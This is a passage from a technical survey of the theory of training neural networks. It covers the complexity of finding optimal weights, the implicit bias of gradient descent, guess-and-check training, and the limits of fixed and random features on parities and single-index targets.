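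On the training examples, however, the network reduces to the linear function Y·Pen[X̄]x. Ordinary least squares on the inputs fits them at least as well, so the ReLU units don't improve the fit. When M = Q, Chen and Muñoz Ewald also found an exact local minimum, whose error differs from the bound by a relative amount of order δ². In companion papers, they construct global minimisers for deep networks when the data are clustered or when the classes can be separated one after another. The optimal weights in these constructions have a simple geometric meaning, but photographs sorted by subject don't form tight clusters of pixel values.

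### Why no general formula exists

The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that some of its problems are harder. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that finding optimal weights is as hard as any problem in this class, but their proof used networks with unusual wiring. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved the same in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) for ordinary networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs.

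The proof translates equations into training examples. A group of examples forces four hidden units into one shape, except for the slope of a single piece, which represents an unknown X. In the plane, each such shape becomes a stripe, and an example placed where three stripes cross can force X + Y = Z. To force X·Y = 1, the proof uses the network's two outputs, whose slopes depend on each other nonlinearly because they share the same hidden units. The network can fit all the examples exactly if and only if the equations have a solution.

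No formula that uses only arithmetic and roots, such as square or cube roots, can give the optimal weights for every training set. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that for every algebraic number, meaning a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, there is a training set of fractions that no network of the given size fits perfectly unless its weights involve that number. One such number is the real solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, about 1.167, which cannot be written using whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. The lack of a formula does not rule out fast computation, since computers find eigenvalues quickly without one. The completeness result is a more serious obstacle because it makes a fast exact algorithm unlikely too.

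With a single output the problem is in NP. One can solve it by trying every combination of the units' on-off patterns and solving a constrained least-squares problem for each, which takes time proportional to 2ᵏn^(dk) for k units, d inputs and n examples. With ten units, two inputs and 100 examples, that is about 10⁴³. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) extends this search to deeper networks in which every hidden unit feeds only one other unit. The time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows in proportion to d·w·2ʷ, where w is the width.

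### Near-optimal weights and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Weights do not need infinitely many correct digits in practice. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest that rounding to a few digits may be enough, which might put approximate training in NP, but they know of no proof. For networks with one output, Froese and Hertrich point out that even deciding whether a perfect fit exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible error unless P = NP. They leave open whether it is also hard to get within a small additive amount of the lowest error when the number of inputs is fixed. These, too, are worst-case results for networks with few units.

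Several more precise results have lost their support. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, checked in Lean. The following lower bounds on training time therefore no longer have a proof:

- *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) ruled out training a single ReLU in time n^(o(d)), which means that the exponent of n had to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs d.
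- Froese and Hertrich extended this to fitting a training set exactly with several ReLUs.
- *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) bounded the time needed to come within an error ε of the optimum. Some of its bounds assumed Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis that falls with ETH, while others assumed that finding dense parts of a graph is hard.

The bounds could still be true. The NP-hardness and ∃ℝ-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make training faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

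### A network that memorises

A network that fits every example perfectly can be worthless. As in the threshold method described earlier, project the examples onto a direction that gives each one a different position tᵢ. For each example, add the three units

(yᵢ/ε)·[ReLU(t − tᵢ + ε) − 2·ReLU(t − tᵢ) + ReLU(t − tᵢ − ε)]

where t is the position of the input. The sum is a narrow tent, with height yᵢ at the example and zero beyond a distance ε. Adding the tents reproduces every label, including labels chosen by coin flips. With 1,000 examples spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the network returns zero on 99.8% of the interval. Its training error is zero, and its test error is nearly that of a network that always returns zero.

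Networks that look more reasonable also give different outputs at inputs between the training examples. At the midpoint (½, ½), the hand-written XOR network returns 1, the one with random hidden units returns 0.69, and the convex program's network returns 0. A method's test error therefore depends on which of the many perfect fits it selects.

### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Gradient descent tends to select certain fits even without a penalty in the loss, which is called its implicit bias. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 by 2 table, all equal to 1, and want the fourth. We represent the table as a linear network, the product W₂W₁ of two weight matrices, and train it on the three known entries. Any fourth entry allows a perfect fit, but if training starts from very small weights, the fourth entry ends up close to 1, the only value that gives the table rank one.

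This happens because directions grow at different speeds. In the word-embedding model of Karkada and colleagues, the direction with eigenvalue λ emerges after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²), where s is its small starting size. With s² = 10⁻⁶, a direction with λ = 2 appears at time 7.3 and one with λ = 1 at time 13.8. Between those times, the embeddings have rank one. In the 2 by 2 table, one direction fits all the known entries before the other has had time to grow, which leaves no error to make the second one grow. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues' derivation drops terms that become small in the limit, and they have not yet bounded those terms rigorously.

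### Guess and check

The volume hypothesis is that most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well. If it were true, any method of finding a fit would work, and the bias of gradient descent wouldn't matter. The direct test is "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training examples, and repeats until one does. This samples from the perfect fits without an optimiser, but it is far too slow for practical use. If a random network has an even chance of getting each of 30 yes-or-no labels right, finding a fit takes about a billion draws.

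*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experiments on guess and check. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein attributed these results to confounding factors in the experiments. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent. Extra depth hurt both methods, though Peleg and Hein were cautious about that finding.

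Alexander and colleagues studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, with the matrix written as a product of d weight matrices of width k. Their proof covers activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which include tanh and no activation at all. As the network widens, the probability that guess and check finds a network that predicts well approaches the probability for a network drawn at random without checking its fit. For normally distributed weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights recovers the matrix at any width when there are two layers, no activation function and suitable measurements, so in this case gradient descent is provably better.

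In the 2 by 2 example, the four entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent normal variables, so keeping only the draws in which three entries are close to 1 doesn't change the distribution of the fourth, which stays centred on zero. This is another case of the neural network Gaussian process. Each column of the table is the network's output for a different input, and the inputs are orthogonal, so the kernel between them is zero for such activation functions. Images resemble one another, so their kernel values aren't zero, and a wide network found by guess and check can predict about as well as that kernel allows. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute over image classifiers.

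Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction far more than the others. In the 2 by 2 example, rank one forces the fourth entry to be 1. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a network with no activation function and a target of rank one, the probability that guess and check finds weights that fit the data but predict badly is at most of order 1/d. The theorem also assumes that the weights are rescaled so that their product has norm 1, and that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. The 2 by 2 example doesn't meet the condition on measurements.

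They confirmed both effects on rank-one 5 by 5 matrices with 15 measurements. At depth two, guess and check became no better than a random draw as the width grew, while gradient descent kept predicting well. At width five, guess and check approached gradient descent's performance as they added layers, up to ten. The same pattern appeared with a leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. With an ordinary ReLU, guess and check needed too many draws to run.

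The deep random network predicts well because it is biased towards low rank, and the target has low rank. One can also impose this bias directly by choosing the completion of the 2 by 2 table with the smallest sum of singular values. That completion has 1 as its fourth entry, which gives a sum of 2, compared with 2.24 if the entry is 0. Finding this minimum is a convex problem, and Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved in 2010 that the same rule recovers low-rank matrices exactly from suitable measurements.

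## Problems on which fixed features provably fall behind

Ridge regression on fixed features is biased towards functions with a small norm. Barron's lower bound proves only that fixed features do badly on the worst function in a large class. More recent theorems cover specific, simple targets that networks with learned hidden weights can learn but fixed features can't at any practical size. These theorems apply only to features that don't depend on the labels, so a construction that computes its hidden weights from the labels may avoid these limits without gradient descent.

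### One neuron as the target

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, used the target ReLU(w*·x + b*), where the d input numbers are independent standard normal variables and the weight vector w* has length d². The learner takes r features from a fixed distribution and combines them with output weights u₁, …, uᵣ. The features can be neurons, deep networks or kernel functions, as long as their size doesn't grow exponentially with d. For some w* and b*, the mean squared error can be 1/50 or less only if

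r · max|uⱼ| ≥ e^(cd)

for some constant c above zero. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For ordinary random hidden weights, this holds for every direction of w*. Gradient-based methods, by contrast, learn a single ReLU neuron efficiently from normally distributed inputs, although the existing proofs mostly leave out the bias b*.

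The theorem requires high accuracy. A neuron with a weight vector of length d² has outputs of order d², so if b* is small, the mean square of the target is d⁴/2. At d = 100 this is 50 million, and an error of 1/50 is about four parts in ten billion of that. Random features could fail to reach that accuracy and still be useful.

### The staircase of kernel learning

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, measured error relative to the size of the target. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and their kernels are rotation-invariant, meaning k(x, x′) depends only on the angle between x and x′. Such kernels include those of random-feature networks and the NTKs of fully connected networks of any depth, provided the initial weights are drawn from the usual normal distribution.

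Any target can be split into parts f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + …, where f_k is what polynomials of degree k add to the best fit by polynomials of lower degree. Suppose that the number of examples n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the test error is then at least about

‖f_{ℓ+1}‖² + ‖f_{ℓ+2}‖² + …

This holds even if someone who knows the target chooses the coefficients of the kernel predictor. Kernel ridge regression reaches this bound with any sufficiently small penalty. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows, one polynomial degree at a time.

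The steps come from the number of independent polynomials of each degree, which in 100 dimensions is 100 for degree 1, 5,049 for degree 2 and 171,600 for degree 3. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it gives every polynomial of the same degree the same eigenvalue, and so it can't learn one of them until it has enough examples to learn nearly all of them.

The table applies the theorem at d = 100 to two targets, a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁, which has practically no part of degree 1 or 2. The percentages are the share of each target's variance that the kernel leaves unexplained.

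| Examples | Highest degree learned | ReLU neuron | x₁³ − 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 27% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 100 million to 10 billion | 4 | 1.4% | 0% |

The theorem is about large d and ignores constants, so at d = 100 the steps probably come somewhat earlier than these powers of 100.

Ghorbani and colleagues compare this with a proof that gradient descent on a single neuron has error of order (d·log d)/n once the number of examples, n, exceeds a constant times d·log d. At d = 100, d·log d is about 460, so ignoring the constant, 46,000 examples bring the error to about 1%. A kernel has to learn the degree-6 polynomials before the ReLU neuron's unexplained share falls below 1%, which takes more than a billion examples even counting only the independent polynomials of that degree.

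This comparison favours gradient descent in one respect, because it trains a single neuron with the same activation function as the target, while the kernel is not given that function. The proof also places technical conditions on the activation function. The d·log d scaling does not hold for every target that depends on one direction. For x₁³ − 3x₁, the pull on a neuron's weights towards the right direction is proportional to the square of their overlap with it. That overlap is about 0.1 for a random start in 100 dimensions, so the pull starts about a hundred times weaker than it would be near the solution.

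With unlimited data, the number of hidden units m limits the fit in the same stepwise way. When m is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features fit the part of the target up to degree ℓ, and NTK features fit one degree more. But the NTK has d times as many adjustable weights, so the two do equally well for the same number of weights. Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that when both m and n are limited, the smaller one determines the fit.

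Ghorbani and colleagues also tested networks in which they solved only for the output weights. On a quadratic target, the sum of the first half of the squared inputs minus the sum of the second half, random features did no better than a constant prediction in up to 100 dimensions. NTK features failed in the same way on a cubic target, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all inputs. When the researchers instead pointed each hidden weight vector along one of the input axes, with a random length, the error on the cubic target fell well below that of the constant prediction. They did not train the hidden weights, but they used knowledge of the target to choose the axes.

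Photographs and text aren't spread evenly over a sphere. If the inputs vary mostly within a few dimensions, the relevant d may be much smaller than the number of input values, and a kernel may do much better than the table suggests.

### Parities and staircase functions

If each input bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set S of bits is their product, and XOR is the parity of two bits up to a relabelling. When all inputs are equally likely, the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the counting argument behind Barron's lower bound applies. It shows that any m fixed features capture at most a fraction m/N of a parity's variance, on average over N different parities.

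100 bits contain 161,700 sets of three, each with its own parity. Any 8,000 fixed features, whether random or carefully designed, therefore capture on average at most 5% of a three-bit parity. The same limit applies to a kernel predictor fitted to 8,000 examples, because it combines one function per example and none of these functions depends on the labels.

A network needs only a few units to compute a three-bit parity, but gradient descent doesn't find them quickly when all inputs are equally likely, because no single bit correlates with the label. Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that the number of steps it needs is close to the known limit for noise-tolerant methods. Karchmer and Malach point out in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) that parities become much easier for gradient descent when the bits are biased. If each bit averages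 0.5, for example, the product of the label and a bit averages 0.5² = 0.25 for each of the three relevant bits and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for every other bit, so the first gradient already shows which bits matter.

In a staircase function, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the target provides this help. At the start only x₁ correlates with the label, so gradient descent increases the weights on x₁. A ReLU neuron with a large positive weight on x₁ is on when x₁ = 1 and off when x₁ = −1. Its slope is (1 + x₁)/2, so the gradient for its weight on x₂ now contains the average of x₁x₂ · x₁x₂/2, which is ½ instead of 0. Once the neuron depends on x₁ and x₂, its weight on x₃ gets a nonzero gradient in the same way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved in 2022, for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit, that a property of this kind is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples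 proportional to d. Fixed features gain nothing from the order of the terms, since the last term is still one of 161,700 possible products of three bits.

Deeper networks have a similar advantage. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) proves that for some simple targets a residual network, which adds each layer's output to its input, can reach a much lower test error than any kernel method with the same number of examples.

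### Parities that linear algebra solves

If the parity may involve any number of the d bits, a closed-form method does much better than gradient descent. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The label is then s₁x₁ + … + s_dx_d, reduced to 0 or 1 according to whether the sum is even or odd. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown s. For instance, the examples (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1) with labels 1, 1 and 0 give

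s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and third equations together give s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of the first and third bits.

Gaussian elimination does this for any number of bits. With 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the set with about 99.9% probability, and solving for it takes about a million operations. The weights then follow from the threshold method for XOR. For a set of k bits, the network feeds their sum to k ReLU units with thresholds 0, 1, …, k − 1 and output weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. This construction uses no gradient descent, but it needs correct labels because every equation must hold exactly.

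Gradient descent has almost no signal to follow when learning a parity. At any given weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the set S is the correlation between the parity and some function of the input. The 2^d possible parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squared correlation, averaged over them, is at most 1/2^d of that function's mean square. For 100 bits, the typical correlation is about 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting it above sampling noise would take about 10³⁰ examples. According to *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026), researchers strongly believe that standard networks can't learn parities efficiently by gradient methods, although specially designed networks can simulate Gaussian elimination while they train.

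### Dimension complexity

Most of the advantages of learned features described so far assume a particular distribution of inputs. To find out whether any advantage holds for every distribution, we need a measure of fixed features that doesn't depend on the distribution. One such measure is dimension complexity, which is defined for a class of targets that each label every input +1 or −1. It is the smallest number p for which some set of p fixed features can represent every target in the class, meaning that each target equals the sign of a weighted sum of those features on every input.

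The set of all 16 labellings of the four XOR inputs has dimension complexity four. The features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ can produce all of them, while any three features can produce at most 14. The dimension complexity of the set of all parities of d bits grows exponentially with d.

A linear method learns a class under any input distribution if the class has small dimension complexity and the features are easy to compute. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether, conversely, a class that gradient descent learns under every distribution must have small dimension complexity. *VALG* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for machine-learning theory, states the question precisely as whether the dimension complexity is at most a constant times T·S if stochastic gradient descent with T steps on a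 fully connected ReLU network with S weights learns the class under every distribution.

The second question is about statistical-query algorithms instead of gradient descent. Such an algorithm chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ, without access to individual examples. Gradients are averages of this kind, so these algorithms are a common stand-in for gradient descent. For an algorithm that makes q queries, the proposed limit on the dimension complexity was a constant times q/τ².

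The agents in *VALG* proved only restricted versions. In one of them, the answer to the first question is yes, because the inputs themselves are good enough features. This version assumes a two-layer network without biases, targets whose label flips when every input changes sign, and an error below about 1/(2d). The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which makes the relevant part of the network linear.

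### Patel's answer for statistical queries

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) shows that the answer to the second question is no. Each input has m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits. A target has one condition per block, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and the label is +1 if at least one of the m conditions holds.

The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c. The bound comes from arranging the labels in a table with one row for each target and one column for each input. With p features, each label is the sign of the corresponding entry in a matrix of rank at most p, so the dimension complexity is the lowest rank of any matrix with these signs. Razborov and Sherstov proved in 2010 that this rank is exponential in m for a closely related table.

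The learning algorithm starts from a method that is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose that about half of the labels are +1, since otherwise a constant answer already beats chance. Every positive example satisfies at least one of the m conditions, so some condition holds with probability at least 1/(3m). Predicting +1 exactly when this condition holds is right on every negative example and on the positive examples that satisfy it, so its accuracy is at least ½ + 1/(5m). Known algorithms find a nearly optimal condition on the m² bits of a block with about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting, a standard way to combine many weak predictors into a strong one, then reduces the error to 1%.

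The number of queries grows like 2^(m^(2/3)) and the dimension complexity like 2^(cm), so no polynomial in the number of queries bounds the dimension complexity. However, this algorithm doesn't train a neural network.

### Barzilai's answer for a ReLU network

Barzilai proved in October 2026 that a two-layer ReLU network learns Patel's class under every input distribution. The network has a separate group of hidden units for each block, and each unit receives the block's bits together with their negations. Training has two stages:

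1. The hidden layer takes one step of signSGD, which moves each weight by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the error, or leaves it alone if its gradient is zero. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds random noise to each unit's bias, separately for each example.
2. The hidden layer then stays fixed, and stochastic gradient descent fits the output weights with the logistic loss. This problem is convex.

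The noise switches each unit on for a random selection of the examples. The proof relies on the rare units that are on for only a few examples, all of them positive. For such a unit, the step adds 1 to the weight of every bit or negated bit that is on in at least one of those examples and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Suppose the condition on a block of four bits is "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and a unit is initially on only for the examples 1100 and 1001, which both meet it. Between them, these examples switch on every input except "bit 3" and "not bit 1". After the step, ignoring its small initial weights, the unit computes ReLU(b − v), where v is the number of these two inputs that are on and b depends on the unit's starting bias. If b = 1, the output is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so one step has produced the right feature.

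With larger blocks, a few examples usually leave extra bits in the count, so one unit isn't enough. The proof combines many units into a product of two factors. One is a cut-off that is zero when the count exceeds a limit r, and the other is a polynomial that separates inputs that meet the condition from those that don't. A suitable count takes on the order of m²/r examples, and the polynomial has a degree of about √r. The required width grows exponentially in both numbers, and r = m^(4/3) makes both equal to m^(2/3). The number of weights times the number of examples, which bounds the computation, is then at most

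exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)))

for an expected classification error of ε, compared with a dimension complexity of 2^Ω(m), where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m. If the training time is R, any fixed feature map needs at least R^(c(log R)^(1/3)) features, for some constant c, which grows faster than any power of R.

This gap appears only at impractical sizes. With ε = 0.1 and all constants ignored, m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε) falls below m only when m reaches about 70 million, and the inputs then have more than 10²³ bits. The theorem also addresses a looser form of the question in *VALG*, because the network is split into blocks and the algorithm isn't plain stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise can do the same. Since a single step sets the hidden layer, the result shows a gap between features that use the labels and features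 that don't, but it is little evidence about the value of long training.

### The collapse to random features

Karchmer and Malach seem to prove the opposite, in the sense that random features can approximate most targets in any class that gradient descent learns under every input distribution. Suppose that mini-batch gradient descent learns a class to an error of at most 1/10 under every input distribution, with T steps, p weights and gradients rounded to multiples of c. Then for any probability distribution over the targets, there is a distribution of random features such that a number of them polynomial in Tp/c² approximates most targets as closely as one likes, under every input distribution.

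Both theorems hold because they ask different things of the fixed features:

| | Barzilai | Karchmer and Malach |
|---|---|---|
| Targets covered | Every target in the class | Most targets, under a chosen distribution |
| Accuracy | The right label on every input | A small average error |
| Features | One feature map for the whole class | Random features suited to the chosen distribution of targets |

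They even hold for the same class. The complexity of Patel's algorithm limits how many nearly uncorrelated targets his class can contain, and Karchmer and Malach's proof turns that limit into a number of random features, which is again exponential in m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. That many random features can approximate most of Patel's targets, but getting every label right for every target takes 2^(cm) features. Karchmer and Malach give a more extreme example with n-bit inputs, where the dimension complexity is exponential in n^(1/4) but the number of random features needed for an approximation doesn't grow with n.

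The collapse doesn't make random features a practical replacement for a trained network, because the number of features in the proof grows as about the 24th power of Tp/c². For a million weights and a thousand steps, the bound is 10²¹⁶ features even with the coarsest rounding. The theorem also fails if the rounding is finer than c = 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, because gradient descent on a specially built network can then simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

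Karchmer and Malach read their result mainly as a limit on gradient descent, which loses most of its advantage over random features if it has to work for every input distribution. The advantage is large for the single neuron and the staircase functions because their inputs follow a favourable distribution. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026) makes a related argument, that deep learning succeeds in practice because real problems aren't the worst case.

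## How little adaptation is enough

When the target depends on a few directions of the input, a short formula that uses the labels once can be enough to do better than the lower bounds allow for fixed features.

### Finding the direction from an average

Let the input x be d independent standard normal numbers and let the label be y = (w·x)², where w is an unknown vector of length 1. This is a single-index model, a target that depends on the input only through its projection on one direction. As explained earlier, a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn such a target. A single matrix gives the direction with far fewer:

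E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = 2wwᵀ

Here xxᵀ is the table of all products xᵢxⱼ. To check the identity, we can choose coordinates in which w points along the first axis, so y = x₁². The first diagonal entry is then E[x₁²(x₁² − 1)] = 3 − 1 = 2, since the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. Every other diagonal entry is E[x₁²]·E[xⱼ² − 1] = 0. The off-diagonal entries average to zero because each changes sign when one of the inputs does. The only eigenvector of 2wwᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue is w, up to a sign that doesn't affect (w·x)².

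The average of yᵢ(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I) over n examples estimates the expectation. For 10,000 examples and d = 100, computing this average takes on the order of 10⁸ operations, and finding its top eigenvector w takes a few million more. A hidden layer of units ReLU(±w·x + b) with random biases b then has to fit a function of one number, w·x, instead of 100, and ridge regression finds the output weights.

The noise in the averaged matrix is of order √(d/n), so w stands out once n is a suitable multiple of d. Capping very large labels first keeps a single one from producing a false top eigenvector. Methods of this kind are called spectral estimators. *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (2025) derives the label transformation that lets them detect several hidden directions from the fewest examples. Choosing this transformation requires knowing how the directions are correlated with one another,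 but not the directions themselves.

The identity relies on normal inputs with a known covariance. For other inputs, such as the pixels of photographs, the matrix can have large eigenvalues unrelated to w. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) extends spectral estimators to other distributions that are the same in every direction. Recursive feature machines use a related matrix without assuming a distribution. They are kernel methods that repeatedly re-estimate the important directions from their own fit.

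### When the average is zero

For a general target y = g(w·x), the same calculation gives

E[yx] = E[g(z)z]·w and E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = E[g(z)(z² − 1)]·wwᵀ

where z is a standard normal variable. For a ReLU the first average is w/2, so simply averaging the inputs weighted by their labels finds the direction. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, both averages are zero.

The first three Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero when z is a standard normal variable. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree, starting from 1, of a Hermite polynomial whose product with g has a nonzero average. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, needs about d^(k−1) examples when the information exponent k is above 2, and about d otherwise, ignoring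 logarithmic factors.

Gradient descent on squared error uses each fresh label only by multiplying it by some function of the input. Transforming the labels first removes this restriction. For the cubic target y = z³ − 3z, where z = w·x, we have y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², so the label exceeds 2 exactly when z does and, by symmetry, falls below −2 exactly when z does. If we keep only the examples with labels beyond ±2, reverse the sign of the inputs whose labels are negative, and average these inputs, the expected result is 2.37w.

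About 4.6% of examples pass the cut-off, which is 455 out of 10,000. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the average of those 455 and w is about 0.98. The best function of the projection onto this average leaves about 11% of the target's variance unexplained. With 100,000 examples, that falls to about 1%. A rotation-invariant kernel, as described earlier, needs about a million examples for the same target.

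*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. The cut-off lowers it from 3 to 1 for the cubic. For polynomials it is never above 2 (a result restated in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). It is 2 for even polynomials, because w and −w give the same labels and no weighted average of the inputs can distinguish them.

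The table gives the number of examples needed, without constants or logarithmic factors, with z = w·x:

| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Rotation-invariant kernel | One pass of gradient descent | Best efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d |
| z times independent normal noise | infinite | 2 | never | never | d |

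In the last row, the label averages zero at every input, so the best prediction under squared error is always zero. But the squared label averages z², and w can be recovered from its matrix.

Damian and colleagues (2024) constructed smooth target functions with every possible generative exponent k*, and those with k* above 2 remain hard to learn. They proved that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can find w for these targets with far fewer than d^(k*/2) examples, and they gave an estimator that succeeds with about that many. Searching all directions needs only on the order of d examples but takes exponential time. The lower bound doesn't cover algebraic methods, some of which recover w from noise-free labels |w·x| with fewer examples than other efficient methods seem to need.

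### One large gradient step

A single gradient step computes a similar average. If the network's output starts at zero, the step moves wⱼ along the sum of yᵢaⱼσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ described earlier. In high dimensions, a random wⱼ is almost at right angles to w, so to a first approximation σ′ can be replaced by its average. Every neuron then moves along the same vector, the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so the step adds a rank-one matrix to the random starting weights.

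Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved what a single gradient step on the hidden layer achieves when the output layer is then solved by ridge regression on fresh examples. Their results hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons grow in proportion. They divide the output of a network of width m by √m and start the output weights at size 1/√m, so each neuron's gradient is of order 1/m. A step size of order √m improves on random features but can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. A step size of order m moves each neuron by about as much as its starting length. For some single-index targets, this larger step achieves a lower error than any rotation-invariant kernel can with a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs.

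Since the common direction estimates E[yx], the rank-one term helps only when the information exponent is 1. Dandi and colleagues also require this exponent, and they show that the direction can be treated as exactly w once the step uses at least d^(1+ε) examples, for any ε above zero. They then derive an exact formula for the test error after the output layer is solved. The formula depends on the spread of the starting output weights, because those weights determine how far each neuron moves.

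*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses the next term of the gradient. The method first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, so each neuron's expected gradient is close to −2aⱼHwⱼ/√(2π), where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over inputs. For normal inputs, H equals E[y(xxᵀ − I)], so the gradient step multiplies each random weight vector by the same matrix that a spectral estimator uses. With weight decay set to cancel the starting weights, the new hidden weights are random vectors that lie almost entirely in the space of relevant directions.

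For a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, the theorem requires:

- a step size of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, because the gradient's length is about 1/√d
- on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples
- a width of order rᵖ
- a matrix H of rank r, so that it reveals every relevant direction

With d = 100, r = 3 and p = 4, the formula gives 38,100 examples, compared with 10⁸ for a fixed kernel. In a test with ten inputs and a target with equal degree-2 and degree-4 parts, one gradient step followed by solving for the output layer reached near-zero error at width 100. Random features and the NTK learned only the degree-2 part, even at width 1,000.

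The d² requirement comes from using the matrix only once. A random weight vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction, so multiplying it by H gives a signal of that order. The noise in the estimated matrix is of order √(d/n), so the signal is larger only if n exceeds about d². An eigenvector calculation needs only on the order of d examples, because it finds the direction that the matrix stretches most and doesn't rely on a single random vector's small overlap with it.

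Barzilai's signSGD step is a third way to set hidden weights from a single gradient, in that case for inputs made of bits.

### Several steps as power iteration

Repeating the multiplication is a standard method for finding eigenvectors, called power iteration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network does this near its starting point. With the whole dataset reused at each step, the hidden weights are repeatedly multiplied by a matrix built from

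(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss at output zero for example i. The loss function thus acts as the label transformation. Squared error leaves the labels as they are, but an absolute or Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, changes them. The network learns the target from about d examples in about d² time, both of which are optimal up to factors smaller than any power of d.

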